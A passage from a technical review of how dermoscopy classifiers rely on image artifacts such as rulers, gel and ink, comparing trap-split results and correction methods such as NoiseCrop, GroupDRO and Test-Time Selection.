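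The last column of the table gives the AUC on the test images for a program that uses only one artifact and treats it as a sign of whichever diagnosis it accompanies in training. These values are calculated from Zaigrajew and colleagues' counts of the artifacts in the first 2020 split.

| Artifact | Training, benign | Training, malignant | Test, benign | Test, malignant | Test AUC, this artifact alone |
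|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 31% | 81% | 86% | 8% | 0.11 |
| Gel borders | 13% | 24% | 64% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Gel bubbles | 58% | 35% | 27% | 84% | 0.21 |
| Ink | 4% | 17% | 52% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Dark corners | 27% | 61% | 55% | 7% | 0.26 |
| Hair | 72% | 41% | 34% | 75% | 0.29 |
| Patches | 8% | 1% | 12% | 0% | 0.56 |

A program that looked only for rulers would have an AUC of 0.11, far below both networks. A program that looked only for any one of the other artifacts, except patches, would also score well below 0.5. If the networks relied mainly on these artifacts, something else must have raised their scores, most likely the lesion.

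An invented network shows how the two kinds of evidence can cancel. Suppose its score is the sum of a lesion part and a ruler part. The lesion part follows a bell curve for each diagnosis and is on average 1.3 standard deviations higher for melanomas, which by itself gives an AUC of 0.82. A ruler adds 1.6 standard deviations. With the ruler rates of this test set, the pairs of one melanoma and one benign lesion divide as follows:

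| Which image has a ruler | Share of test pairs | Melanoma scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Only the benign lesion | 79% | 42% |
| Both or neither | 20% | 82% |
| Only the melanoma | 1% | 98% |

The weighted average is 0.50. On images with the ruler rates of the training set, the same network would have an AUC of 0.89. The network still uses the lesion's appearance, but in four out of five test pairs the ruler favors the benign image, which scores higher in most of those pairs.

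ResNet-18's AUC is below 50%, which means that the misleading evidence slightly outweighs the rest. Reversing the networks' scores would raise their AUC on the trap test to about 55%, but would lower it from 72.2% to 27.8% on the dermoscopic Atlas images.

The same reasoning makes it risky to compare networks by their trap scores. Inception-v4 scored eight points higher than ResNet-18 on the trap test, but it also scored six points higher on the Atlas. It may depend on artifacts as much as ResNet-18 does and just be better at classifying lesions.

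### NoiseCrop with an ordinarily trained network

If lesion and artifact evidence cancel each other out, removing the artifacts from the test images should bring the score back up without retraining. Bissoto and colleagues tried this in 2022 with a procedure they call NoiseCrop. It starts with a mask of the lesion, which is hand-drawn if available and predicted by a network otherwise, and puts a convex outline around the mask to smooth over small errors. It then replaces every pixel outside the outline with random color values. Finally, it crops and enlarges the image until the lesion fills as much of the frame as its proportions allow, which removes lesion size as a clue.

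Changing only the test images raised the ordinarily trained ResNet-50's AUC from 0.58 on the unaltered trap test to above 0.72 on the NoiseCrop images. In the 2023 paper, the same step raised the score for ordinary training from 58.4% to 72.7%.

Hair and gel bubbles can survive NoiseCrop because they can lie inside the lesion's outline, but they can hardly explain the gain. At level 1, hair has opposite correlations with melanoma in training and test, so a network that relied on it would score lower. Gel bubbles have a correlation of only about 0.05 in both, too weak to raise an AUC to 0.72. The network must have learned something about the lesions themselves, even though artifacts were highly predictive in its training set.

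NoiseCrop makes several changes at once, and neither paper reports how much each contributes. Enlarging a small lesion may reveal detail the network would otherwise miss. It also removes any misleading link between lesion size and diagnosis, which the solver may have created by sorting images by dark corners. Part of the 14-point gain could come from the enlargement rather than from removing the background. Testing the noise and the enlargement separately would distinguish their effects.

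The procedure also has drawbacks, so 0.72 may understate how much the network learned about lesions. Bissoto and colleagues themselves objected in 2023 that NoiseCrop discards useful information in the healthy skin and that the noise is itself a distribution shift, because the network never saw such backgrounds in training. NoiseCrop lowers the score at low bias levels. In 2022 they suggested that this loss may be illusory, since using artifacts raises the score on an unaltered test at those levels. But the lost skin information and unfamiliar noise would also lower the score, and the plotted curves cannot separate these causes.

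The papers also disagree about what the networks learned. The 2022 paper takes the jump to 0.72 as a sign that networks learn correct features even from heavily biased data. The 2023 paper on test-time selection claims that ordinarily trained models at level 1 "abdicate from learning robust features" and rely entirely on biases. Its own NoiseCrop result contradicts this, because replacing the background could not bring a network to 72.7% if it had learned no lesion features.

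### The 2023 study of distribution shifts

Bissoto and colleagues examined this question more systematically in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*. A correlation shift means a feature such as a ruler correlates differently with the diagnosis in the test set than in the training set. A diversity shift means the test images contain patterns absent from training, such as those of another hospital or camera. Real test sets usually have both shifts, but researchers tend to study them separately.

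The study has three parts. The first uses nine yes/no tasks built from ImageNet, such as telling constructions from insects. The second uses melanomas and benign lesions from HAM10000. Both use the colored squares mentioned earlier, each covering about 8% of the image. In the third, Bissoto and colleagues reinterpret their 2022 trap-split results without training new networks.

For the skin-cancer experiment, they fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 6,128 HAM10000 images, starting from a version trained on ImageNet. The share of images whose color matched their diagnosis rose from 52% to 80% in steps of four points. They averaged ten runs at each level and tested the networks on images with four kinds of squares:

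- squares in the training colors, with the same link to the diagnosis
- squares in the training colors, with a different link
- no squares
- squares in colors that never appeared in training

The researchers repeated the tests on 8,201 images from BCN20000 and on the 839 clinical photographs from the Atlas, which differ more from the training images. They could change the square's color or remove it without changing the lesion, which is not possible with a trap split.

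#### Weak bias

As color matched diagnosis more often in training, scores rose on tests that kept this link and fell on tests that changed it. The change was linear on the logit scale and already visible at matches between 52% and 60%. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that a clue slightly better than chance is enough to "poison" a model, and that weak biases may accumulate unnoticed.

A program that used only the color of the square would have an AUC equal to the match percentage, from 0.52 to 0.80. The low end of this range is the realistic one, because a single real artifact, the ruler in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.15, gave an AUC of 0.565, comparable to a match of about 56%.

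"Poison" overstates the effect at 52%, however. Any learner that minimizes its average loss should use a weak clue a little. Suppose the lesion alone suggests a 50% chance of melanoma and the color is independent of the lesion's appearance. An ideal learner should then move to 52% when the color matches 52% of the time, and to 80% when it matches 80% of the time. The experiment is good evidence against a threshold below which networks ignore a clue, but such a small shift matters mainly in borderline cases. The study has no run with a 50% match, which would have given a direct baseline for the smallest effects.

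The worry that weak clues add up is better founded. Seven independent clues, each matching the label 56% of the time, would together raise an ideal learner's confidence from 50% to 84% if they all pointed the same way. All seven would rarely agree, but partial agreement would be common.

#### Lesion features after biased training

When the test images had no squares, or squares in new colors, performance hardly depended on how biased the training had been. For the ImageNet tasks, Bissoto and colleagues found that the slope of performance against training bias was 1.17 with the training colors and the same link, but only 0.13 without squares and 0.14 with new colors. They report the same pattern for skin lesions, though only in plots. The networks had learned the relevant features along with the shortcut, and used them when the shortcut was missing.

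This agrees with the NoiseCrop result and comes from a cleaner experiment, since removing a square from the border leaves the rest of the image unchanged. But when the color is wrong in at least one image out of five, learning the lesion still helps a network classify correctly, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a shortcut that never fails. The trap splits are probably close to the upper end of the tested range. By the earlier rough calculation, the seven artifacts together have a correlation of about 0.62 with melanoma in the level 1 training set, and an 80% match corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 when both diagnoses are equally common.

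#### Unfamiliar images

Bissoto and colleagues found that networks relied less on the shortcut when the images were unfamiliar, the opposite of what they had expected. On ImageNet subclasses absent from training, the slope fell from 1.17 to 0.98 when the link stayed the same, and its size fell from 1.22 to 1.10 when the link changed. The reductions are modest, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. This may be because unfamiliar images make the network's scores noisier, so a square that contributes the same amount changes fewer rankings. If the effect also holds for dermoscopy, a test set from another hospital would reveal less of a network's dependence on artifacts than a trap test does.

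### Not learned, or learned and outweighed

The trap score alone does not show whether a network never learned the lesion or learned it but gave more weight to artifacts. Comparing melanomas with benign lesions that have the same artifacts would help, and requires no new images. In the invented example, the AUC is 0.50 over the whole test set but 0.82 among images without rulers. The first 2020 test set has about 141 melanomas and 89 benign lesions without rulers, enough to measure an AUC near 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.03. The other artifacts' correlations with diagnosis would still be reversed within this group, so a high AUC would be strong evidence that the network learned the lesion, but a low one would not show that it failed to. Bissoto recommended such subgroup comparisons in 2024, but the trap-split papers do not report them.

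Researchers could also freeze the trained network and fit only a new final layer, using images in which artifacts and diagnosis are unrelated. If the new layer ranked lesions well, the network's internal features would have to contain diagnostic information. Researchers would need to run the same test on the network before its training on skin images, because features learned from everyday photographs may already separate some lesions.

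The presence of artifact information in a model's features does not show that the model uses it. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could detect four artifacts with a mean AUC of 0.91 from the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model that they had not trained on skin lesions.

The most direct evidence of preference comes from adding an artifact to an image that the classifier gets right. *S²COPE* (2026) did this with colored patches, which accompany benign lesions in ISIC data. It tested a small classifier trained on top of a frozen vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. After a patch was inserted, the classifier got 74.9% of the malignant images it had previously classified correctly wrong. The lesion did not change, so the patch must have caused these errors. However, some of the original correct answers may have depended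 on the absence of a patch rather than on the lesion.

The heat maps from 2022 are weaker evidence. Bissoto and colleagues found that the ordinary network's map highlighted a ruler for many melanomas it misclassified in the trap test. For some other errors, the map correctly highlighted the lesion. They picked the published examples by hand, and a map of where a network responds does not show what the network would have predicted without the ruler.

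### Newer networks

In their slides, Bissoto, Barata and Valle (2023) encouraged other researchers to test their models on trap splits. Newer kinds of networks have since appeared in related work, but there seems to be no published trap-test AUC for a vision transformer or for a model pretrained on dermatology images.

SwordBench comes closest, since it uses the first 2020 split with three modern pretrained models, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. But it measures how well artifacts can be detected in the models' features and how much diagnostic accuracy changes when the artifacts are removed, so its results do not show how much diagnostic performance drops on the trap test.

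Other recent studies use different biased data. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) trained four networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on ISIC images in which colored patches accompany nevi. *ICON decomposition* (2026) inserted an artificial microscope border into ISIC 2019 images and trained one model at each of nine levels of bias, from 10% to 90%. Their scores are not comparable with the trap scores because the artifacts and the strength of their link with the diagnosis differ.

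The published baselines therefore come from convolutional networks designed in 2015 and 2016. A newer network might classify lesions well enough to score higher on the same trap test, even if it relied on artifacts just as much.

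## Correction methods tested on trap splits

Bissoto and colleagues first tried to correct their networks in 2020 with Learning Not to Learn, a method Kim and colleagues introduced in 2019. The method trains a network to diagnose lesions while making its internal features less useful for detecting artifacts. Later methods change how much weight each training error gets, or leave the trained network unchanged and limit what it can use in each test image.

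### Learning Not to Learn

Bissoto and colleagues divided a ResNet into a feature extractor (the first two of its four blocks) and a diagnosis head (the other two blocks and a final layer). They then added seven artifact heads. Each is a single linear layer that tries to detect one artifact from the extracted features. Training has two phases:

1. For 100 passes through the images, the extractor and the diagnosis head learn to diagnose lesions in the ordinary way. The version with the best validation loss goes on to the second phase.
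2. For another 100 passes, the artifact heads learn to detect artifacts while the diagnosis training continues. The extractor receives the artifact heads' gradients with the sign reversed, so it changes in the direction that makes artifacts harder to detect.

Let $L_d$ be the loss of the diagnosis head, $L_k$ the loss of artifact head $k$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the seven artifact losses are simply added up, each step changes the extractor's parameters $\theta$ as follows:

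$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla L_d - 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{7}\nabla L_k\right)$$

The minus sign before 0.3 is the reversal. Without it, the extractor would learn to help the artifact heads.

A trap training set makes this difficult because the diagnosis is correlated with the artifacts. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues' counts for the first 2020 split, about 40% of the training images with a ruler show melanoma, compared with 6% of those without one. A feature that perfectly encoded only the diagnosis would therefore detect rulers with an AUC of 0.67. The reversed gradient penalizes such a feature too, so the extractor can lose information about the lesion as well as the ruler.

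The artifact heads may also be too weak. A linear layer may fail to detect a ruler in the extracted features even when the diagnosis head, which has two full blocks of its own, can. Bissoto and colleagues tried deeper artifact heads and tried moving the dividing line in ResNet-152 to after the third block, but neither change helped.

The table gives trap-test AUCs in percent. The average-background rows are for networks whose input images all showed the lesion on the same averaged background.

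| Network | Correction | Trap-test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | none | 52.6 ± 1.8 |
| Inception-v4 | average background | 55.8 ± 2.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Learning Not to Learn | 54.5 ± 3.0 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 44.7 ± 1.5 |
| ResNet-18 | average background | 62.4 ± 3.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Learning Not to Learn | 51.4 ± 1.7 |

There is no uncorrected ResNet-152 baseline. The nearest baseline is Inception-v4, a different network, so the 1.9-point difference between it and the corrected ResNet-152 does not measure the effect of the correction. The only comparison within the same architecture is for ResNet-18, where Learning Not to Learn raised the AUC by 6.7 points, to about chance. But the corrected network also had a second training phase of 100 passes, and Bissoto and colleagues do not report an uncorrected network with the same extra training.

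Averaging the background worked much better for ResNet-18, raising the AUC by 17.7 points. Bissoto and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as low, and conclude that researchers should remove bias from a network's features instead of from the pixels. Their argument holds for hair, gel bubbles and rulers that lie on top of the lesion, since a new background leaves them in place. But in their own table, changing the pixels worked better than removing bias from the features.

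### Discover and Cure

*Discover and Cure* compares thirteen training methods on the 2020 splits, including its own, DISC. DISC doesn't use the artifact labels. It tries to find misleading features by itself, in these steps:

1. An ordinarily trained network sorts the training images of each diagnosis into clusters, which DISC combines into environments.
2. An image generator makes 200 pictures for each of many visual concepts, such as "stripes" or "dotted". For skin images, DISC uses only colors and textures.
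3. For each concept, DISC finds the direction in the network's feature space that best separates its pictures from those of other concepts.
4. DISC measures how strongly each environment would push the network's final layer along that direction. If this push varies greatly between environments, DISC treats the concept as misleading.
5. DISC blends pictures of the concept into training images of the other diagnosis. If stripes go with melanoma, for example, it adds stripes to benign lesions.

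DISC repeats the last two steps throughout training. It reached an AUC of 55.1%, compared with 36.4% for ordinary training. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that allow the same final layer to work best in every environment, was the best of the other methods at 45.5%. V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments, scored 24.5%. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that a first network got wrong, scored 33.8%. *Discover and Cure* attributes this failure to the small number of training images that go against the bias.

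DISC scored 18.7 points above its own baseline but only 2.5 points above the uncorrected Inception-v4 from 2020. Baselines for ordinary training range from 36.4% to 52.6% on what are meant to be the same splits, and this 16.2-point spread is larger than the gain from most corrections. One reason for the spread may be that Bissoto and colleagues averaged each prediction over 50 randomly altered copies of the test image.

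The test images may not be quite the same either. *Discover and Cure* lists 154 validation images and 618 test images, which add up to 772, the number of test images that Zaigrajew and colleagues counted in the first split. The validation images may therefore have come from the trap test set. If so, validation would have favored versions of the network that cope with reversed artifacts.

The concepts that DISC found most misleading were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which *Discover and Cure* matches with gel bubbles, rulers and ink. In the training images, these artifacts correlate with the diagnosis with strengths of 0.18, 0.41 and 0.22, respectively. Matching stripes with rulers is plausible. But none of the three concepts obviously corresponds to dark corners (0.30) or hair (0.26), which correlate more strongly with the diagnosis than gel bubbles or ink do.

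### GroupDRO with artifact environments

Group distributionally robust optimization, or GroupDRO, replaces the average loss over all images with the average loss in the worst environment. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of training environments and $n_e$ the number of images in environment $e$. GroupDRO then minimizes

$$R(\theta) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i \in e} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

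In the earlier example, the training half of the moderate trap split has 65 melanomas with a ruler and 35 without, and 60 benign lesions with a ruler and 340 without. A program that calls every lesion with a ruler melanoma and the rest benign is wrong on 95 of the 500 images, or 19%. Suppose another program uses only the lesion and is wrong on 25% of each group. The ruler program has the lower average error, so it looks better under ordinary training. But it is wrong on every melanoma without a ruler, so its worst-environment error is 100%, compared with 25% for the lesion program.

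In their 2022 study, Bissoto and colleagues grouped training images into environments by diagnosis and combination of artifacts. Just over 90 of the 256 possible environments contained any images, and those averaged fewer than 140 images each.

Some environments must be much smaller than that, and a large network can memorize a handful of images. The loss on those images then falls close to zero and GroupDRO stops giving them weight, even if the network would misclassify new images of the same kind. Sagawa and colleagues' version of GroupDRO therefore uses strong regularization and early stopping, and adds $C/\sqrt{n_e}$ to each environment's loss. With $C$ = 1, an environment of four images gets an extra 0.5 and one of 2,500 images gets 0.02, so small environments keep more influence.

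Bissoto and colleagues chose the learning rate, the regularization strength and $C$ on validation images with the same bias as the training images. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 at bias level 1 on ISIC 2019. The figure for NoiseCrop alone comes from their 2023 slides.

| Method | Trap-test AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.58 |
| Representation Self-Challenging | 0.59 |
| GroupDRO | 0.68 |
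| Ordinary training, then NoiseCrop | 0.73 |
| GroupDRO, then NoiseCrop | 0.74 |
| GroupDRO, settings chosen using test data | 0.77 |

Representation Self-Challenging needs no environments. At each training step, it sets the features with the largest gradients to zero, so the network has to learn from the others. The idea is that shortcuts are easy to learn and will be among the removed features. With seven artifacts, however, the network can switch to another artifact when it loses one. Some of the removed features may also describe the lesion. These problems could explain why the method gained only one point.

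GroupDRO gained 10 points. NoiseCrop, which replaces the background and enlarges the lesion in test images, gained 15 points without GroupDRO, and adding GroupDRO raised the score by one more. That extra point could easily be chance, because the scores for NoiseCrop alone had a spread of 3.1 points in a later set of five runs. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that both methods are necessary, but the two seem to solve much the same problem, and once NoiseCrop has removed most of the artifacts from an image, GroupDRO has little left to correct.

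The 0.77 is an upper bound on what a user could expect, because Bissoto and colleagues used information from the test to choose the settings. They give the figure for GroupDRO but elsewhere describe this version as their whole pipeline, so it is unclear whether 0.77 includes NoiseCrop. If it does not, choosing better settings added nine points, nearly as much as GroupDRO itself. Researchers who compare methods on trap splits therefore need to say which images they used to choose the settings.

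Bissoto and colleagues' 2022 table also includes an AUC of 0.54 for Learning Not to Learn, which they note comes from their 2020 paper, where they used ResNet-152 on the ISIC 2018 subset. They list the method among those that failed to improve on ordinary training, but the 0.54 can't support this because it comes from a different network than the rest of the table and a split with a stronger trap. The method did improve ResNet-18 on the splits where the 0.54 was measured.

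### Test-Time Selection

Networks learn lesion features even from biased images, so it may be enough to stop them from using other features. In 2023, Bissoto and colleagues proposed doing this with a few points that a person places on each test image, half on the lesion (positive) and half on artifacts or the background (negative).

The last layer of the feature extractor consists of many channels. Each channel is a coarse map of where in the image the network detects a certain pattern. Test-Time Selection enlarges these maps to the size of the image and reads off each channel's values at the points. If $S_p$ is the sum of a channel's values at the positive points and $S_n$ the sum at the negative points, the channel's score is

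$$S = \alpha S_p - (1-\alpha) S_n$$

The method keeps the 10% of channels with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and passes the result to the network's final classifier. It selects channels separately for each image and never changes the network's parameters.

Suppose one point is on the lesion and one is on a ruler. Channel A has a value of 2.0 at the lesion and 0.5 at the ruler, channel B has 1.0 and 1.5, and channel C has 0.6 and 0. With $\alpha$ = 0.4, their scores are 0.50, −0.50 and 0.24, so A ranks first. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, the scores are 0, −1.00 and 0.12, so C ranks first. A lower $\alpha$ therefore favors channels that don't respond to the artifact, even if they respond only weakly to the lesion.

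The table gives the AUCs in percent at bias level 1, averaged over five runs. All of them use ordinarily trained networks.

| Method | Points per image | Negative points on | α | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | – | 58.4 ± 1.6 |
| T3A | – | – | – | 56.7 ± 3.2 |
| Tent | – | – | – | 54.1 ± 14.5 |
| NoiseCrop | full mask | – | – | 72.7 ± 3.1 |
| Test-Time Selection | 2 | background | 0.4 | 68.2 ± 1.5 |
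| Test-Time Selection | 40 | background | 0.4 | 73.3 ± 2.6 |
| Test-Time Selection | 100 | background | 0.4 | 73.9 ± 2.5 |
| Test-Time Selection | 2 | artifacts | 0.4 | 69.6 ± 1.1 |
| Test-Time Selection | 40 | artifacts | 0.4 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| Test-Time Selection | 2 | artifacts | 0.2 | 72.2 ± 0.9 |
| Test-Time Selection | 40 | artifacts | 0.2 | 75.0 ± 1.1 |

A single pair of points raised the AUC by about 10 percentage points or more. The best result, 75.0%, is 2.3 percentage points above NoiseCrop's, a difference within the spread of NoiseCrop's runs.

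Bissoto and colleagues attribute part of the gain to placing the negative points on artifacts instead of anywhere in the background. But with 40 points and $\alpha$ = 0.4, both placements gave an AUC of 73.3%. The score rose to 75.0% only when they also lowered $\alpha$ to 0.2, and they report no run with background points at that setting. They don't say which images they used to choose $\alpha$ or the 10% cutoff. If they used the trap test, 75.0% is somewhat too high, for the same reason as the 0.77 for GroupDRO.

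T3A and Tent did worse than no correction, but the test conditions were unfavorable to them. Both adapt to a stream of test images. Tent updates parts of the network to make its predictions more certain, and T3A adjusts a typical feature pattern for each diagnosis. Both need many similar images at once, but Bissoto and colleagues assumed that only one image is available at a time. This assumption is realistic for a clinic, but it means the table doesn't show how well either method can do on trap splits.

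The comparison of effort with NoiseCrop is also a little unfair. Bissoto and colleagues count a mask as 50,176 points, one per pixel of a 224 × 224 image, but a person who outlines a lesion does not click on every pixel, and NoiseCrop can use masks drawn by a network. In the experiments with background points, Bissoto and colleagues sampled both kinds of points from the same masks NoiseCrop uses. Two clicks would still be quicker than an outline, but Bissoto and colleagues have not timed anyone doing either.

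In their slides, Bissoto and colleagues leave open how to adapt the method to vision transformers. A bias that covers the whole image, such as a camera's color cast, also remains a problem. A channel that responds equally everywhere gets a negative score when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, so the method tends to remove it. But the color cast also changes the lesion's pixels, so channels that respond to the lesion can still encode it.

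### Heat maps before and after correction

In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues compared heat maps from an ordinary network and a GroupDRO network trained with the same random seed. In two of the three melanomas they show, the ordinary network responds to the artifact and gets the diagnosis wrong, while the GroupDRO network responds to the lesion and gets it right. In the third, the results are reversed. Bissoto and colleagues call such reversals considerably less frequent but give no counts. They also chose these examples only from melanomas that at least one of the networks misclassified. A fair count would cover all test images, including benign ones.

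The 2023 maps also move from the background to the lesion after Test-Time Selection. This is almost guaranteed, because the method keeps the channels that respond most strongly at the points on the lesion and least strongly at the other points. The maps would look better even if the diagnosis did not improve, so evidence of improvement has to come from the AUC.

### A vision transformer with artifact groups

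In *EPVT*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the artifact labels to train a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. They sorted the ISIC 2019 training images into five groups: dark corners (2,351 images), hair (4,884), gel bubbles (1,640), rulers (672) and clean (2,796).

EPVT learns a prompt for each group, a short set of vectors that enters the transformer along with the image. Each prompt combines a part shared by all groups with a small part of its own. For a new image, a small network sets the weight of each prompt. EPVT also blends pairs of training images from different groups, because many images have several artifacts and fit poorly into a single group. For example, if rulers are as common in the training images as Wegley and colleagues found, about 1,700 of the images have one, and more than half of those must be outside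 the ruler group.

Yan and colleagues tested EPVT and an ordinarily trained transformer at six bias levels. They plotted the AUCs but gave a number for only one comparison, a 9.4-point gain for EPVT at level 1. This is close to the gain from GroupDRO on ResNet-50, even though EPVT has no groups for ink, patches or gel borders. Its coarser groups may be good enough, or those three artifacts may matter less. Gel borders have a fairly strong correlation in that test (−0.35), but it is only half as strong in training.

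### The cost at low bias levels

All of these corrections can lower the score when the bias is weak. GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training at low bias levels, as did EPVT at levels 0 and 0.3. NoiseCrop also lowered the score at low bias levels. Bissoto and colleagues reported that Test-Time Selection beat NoiseCrop at every level.

Yan and colleagues, like Bissoto and colleagues, attribute the losses to the advantage that an ordinary network gets from artifacts at these levels. This explanation makes sense at level 0 but is less convincing at level 0.3, where the test is nearly neutral for dark corners, hair and rulers. A network that used these artifacts there would gain almost no advantage and its scores would be noisier, so a correction that removed only artifact information should do at least as well as ordinary training.

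Patches are correlated with benign lesions in both training and test, which could explain part of EPVT's loss at level 0.3. Their test correlation at that level would be about −0.20 by interpolation. But the correction may also discard something useful. GroupDRO, for example, concentrates on the environment with the highest training loss, whose lesions may just be difficult. Improving performance there can make the network worse at the many easier lesions, which matter more for an AUC over the whole test set.

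Zaigrajew and colleagues measured this kind of side effect in 2026 for a correction that removes an artifact from a network's features. If $h$ is the list of features for an image and $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the artifact, the corrected features are

$$\bar{h} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

They applied this to images in the first 2020 split that did not have the artifact, where an ideal correction would change nothing. With DINOv2, diagnostic accuracy changed by an average of 9.0 percentage points across dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers when $v$ was the difference between the average features with and without the artifact. The average change was 1.6 points when $v$ came from a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate the two kinds of image. Both averages are imprecise because they cover four artifacts.

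The trap training set probably explains the larger loss. Since 40% of the images with a ruler show melanoma and only 6% of the others do, the difference between the two groups' average features is partly a difference between melanomas and benign lesions. Removing this direction therefore also removes some information about the diagnosis. Learning Not to Learn has the same problem.

### Correcting for the artifacts that define the test

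GroupDRO had an advantage in these experiments that it would not have in a clinic. Bissoto and colleagues used the same seven labels to build the trap test and to define the training environments, so the environments identify which training images resemble the test, such as melanomas without rulers and benign lesions with them. In practice, nobody has a complete list of the ways images from a new hospital will differ from the training images.

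Even errors in the artifact labels can raise GroupDRO's score. If the ruler detector often flags Barcelona images that have no ruler, the solver will partly reverse the correlation between Barcelona and melanoma in the test, and the environments will partly balance it in training. GroupDRO would then get credit for making the network ignore rulers, when some of the improvement came from making the network ignore the hospital.

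*Discover and Cure* gave its comparison methods less information, defining groups only by the presence of hair. GroupDRO scored 36.4%, the same as ordinary training. Hair is one of seven reversed or partly reversed clues in that test, and rulers are a much stronger one. But the choice of groups may not be the only reason GroupDRO failed, because invariant risk minimization gained nine points with the same hair labels, and the networks and images also differed from those of the 2022 study.

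DISC is a more independent test because it has to find the artifacts without labels, but its score was barely above chance. Test-Time Selection with background points doesn't require information about the artifacts either, but a person or a segmentation network has to mark where the lesion is. Its score of 73.3% suggests that knowing the lesion's location helps a lot, and it may be more useful than knowing the artifacts.

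A stricter experiment would leave one artifact out of the correction. Researchers could build a trap split that reverses only the correlation between rulers and diagnosis, define the environments by the other six artifacts, and see whether GroupDRO still helps. They could strengthen one artifact's correlation with melanoma by duplicating training images of melanomas with that artifact, as Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei did separately for ink and rulers. There seems to be no published test of this kind on the seven-artifact labels.

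In one of their 2023 papers, Bissoto and colleagues are pessimistic about corrections that depend on labels, because people cannot annotate every subtle correlation in a dataset.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

No correction method from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published trap-test AUC, since Zaigrajew and colleagues measured only side effects on the 2020 split.

*S²COPE* uses a vision-language model to describe recurring features in another set of 29,967 ISIC images, such as "orange circular marker", without being given the names of artifacts. It then uses patch labels to help select which groups of descriptions to filter out. The filter found 83.4% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it removed contained one. After retraining on the remaining images, the classifier misclassified 59.9% of the previously correct malignant images when a patch was inserted, down from 74.9%.

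The remaining error rate is high for a classifier whose second training set contained few patches. Some of the errors may come from patches the filter missed. The frozen vision-language model may also represent pasted patches similarly to other features of benign lesions, in which case removing images from the training set would not be enough.

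## Whether other tests agree with trap splits

A network trained on a trap split can fail the trap test and still do fairly well on images from another collection. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues also tested their networks on the Atlas, where Inception-v4 with ordinary training had an AUC of 78.5% on dermoscopic images, compared with 52.6% on the trap test.

A network could score well on the Atlas even if it relies heavily on artifacts, because nobody arranged the artifacts there to mislead it. Other researchers have tested this reliance more directly by comparing a classifier's predictions for the same lesion with and without an artifact.

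### Trap-trained networks on the Atlas

Bissoto and colleagues do not say explicitly which training images they used for the Atlas scores. They write that they used the trap sets for this group of experiments and kept the same five splits throughout, so the networks were probably trained on the trap training sets. The scores are consistent with this. In 2019, an Inception-v4 trained on the whole ISIC 2018 subset scored 83.5% on the same Atlas images, five points higher. A trap training set is about 30% smaller than the whole subset, which could explain some of the difference.

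| Network | Correction | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | none | 52.6 | 78.5 | 63.4 |
| Inception-v4 | average background | 55.8 | 72.4 | – |
| ResNet-152 | Learning Not to Learn | 54.5 | 78.4 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| ResNet-18 | average background | 62.4 | 70.5 | – |
| ResNet-18 | Learning Not to Learn | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |

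The invented network from earlier shows how such a gap can arise. Its AUC is 0.50 on the first 2020 trap test and 0.82 on images without rulers. If half of the melanomas and half of the benign lesions had a ruler, the same network would have an AUC of 0.76, because the rulers would disturb the ranking without favoring either diagnosis.

Testing on the Atlas is probably most like testing on images without rulers, because a network trained on ISIC images may not respond to the Atlas's different style of ruler. The Atlas scores therefore support the earlier conclusion that trap-trained networks learn a good deal about lesions, but they are little help in measuring how much the networks rely on artifacts.

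The best correction for ResNet-18 depends on the test. Averaging the background gave the highest trap score and the lowest Atlas score. This makes sense if averaging helps mainly by removing misleading artifacts, which the Atlas mostly lacks, and hurts by removing useful information in the skin. Poor masks may also have lowered the Atlas score, since software drew the lesion outlines for the Atlas.

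Learning Not to Learn raised ResNet-18's score by 6.7 points on the trap test, 3.8 on the dermoscopic images and 2.4 on the clinical photographs. Bissoto and colleagues write, however, that the largest improvement was on the clinical photographs, and they suggest that such unfamiliar images require better generalization. That claim depends on comparing ResNet-152 with Inception-v4, which are different networks. ResNet-18's gain on the clinical photographs was the smallest of the three and no larger than the spread between runs.

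### Corrections on four external test sets

In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues trained networks at each bias level and tested them on four external sets: PH2 (a small dermoscopic collection), PAD-UFES-20 (smartphone photographs), the Atlas dermoscopic images, and the Atlas clinical images. The table compares the corrected networks with ordinarily trained ones. Bissoto and colleagues plotted these results but gave no numbers.

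| Test set | Images | Artifacts besides hair | GroupDRO | GroupDRO and NoiseCrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 200 | dark corners | better at all levels | worse |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 531 | ink | not described | better at all levels |
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 872 | few dark corners, different rulers | no gain | worse |
| Atlas, clinical | 839 | few dark corners, different rulers | better at high levels | worse |

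Bissoto and colleagues count this as an improvement on three of the four sets, but no single method improved on all three. GroupDRO alone did better on two, and GroupDRO combined with NoiseCrop did better on the third. These results therefore don't show which method to choose in advance for a new hospital.

As the training data became more biased, scores on the external sets changed much less than scores on the trap test. They fell slightly on PH2 and rose slightly on PAD-UFES-20. Stronger bias can raise a score if an artifact occurs with the same diagnosis in the test set as in the biased training set.

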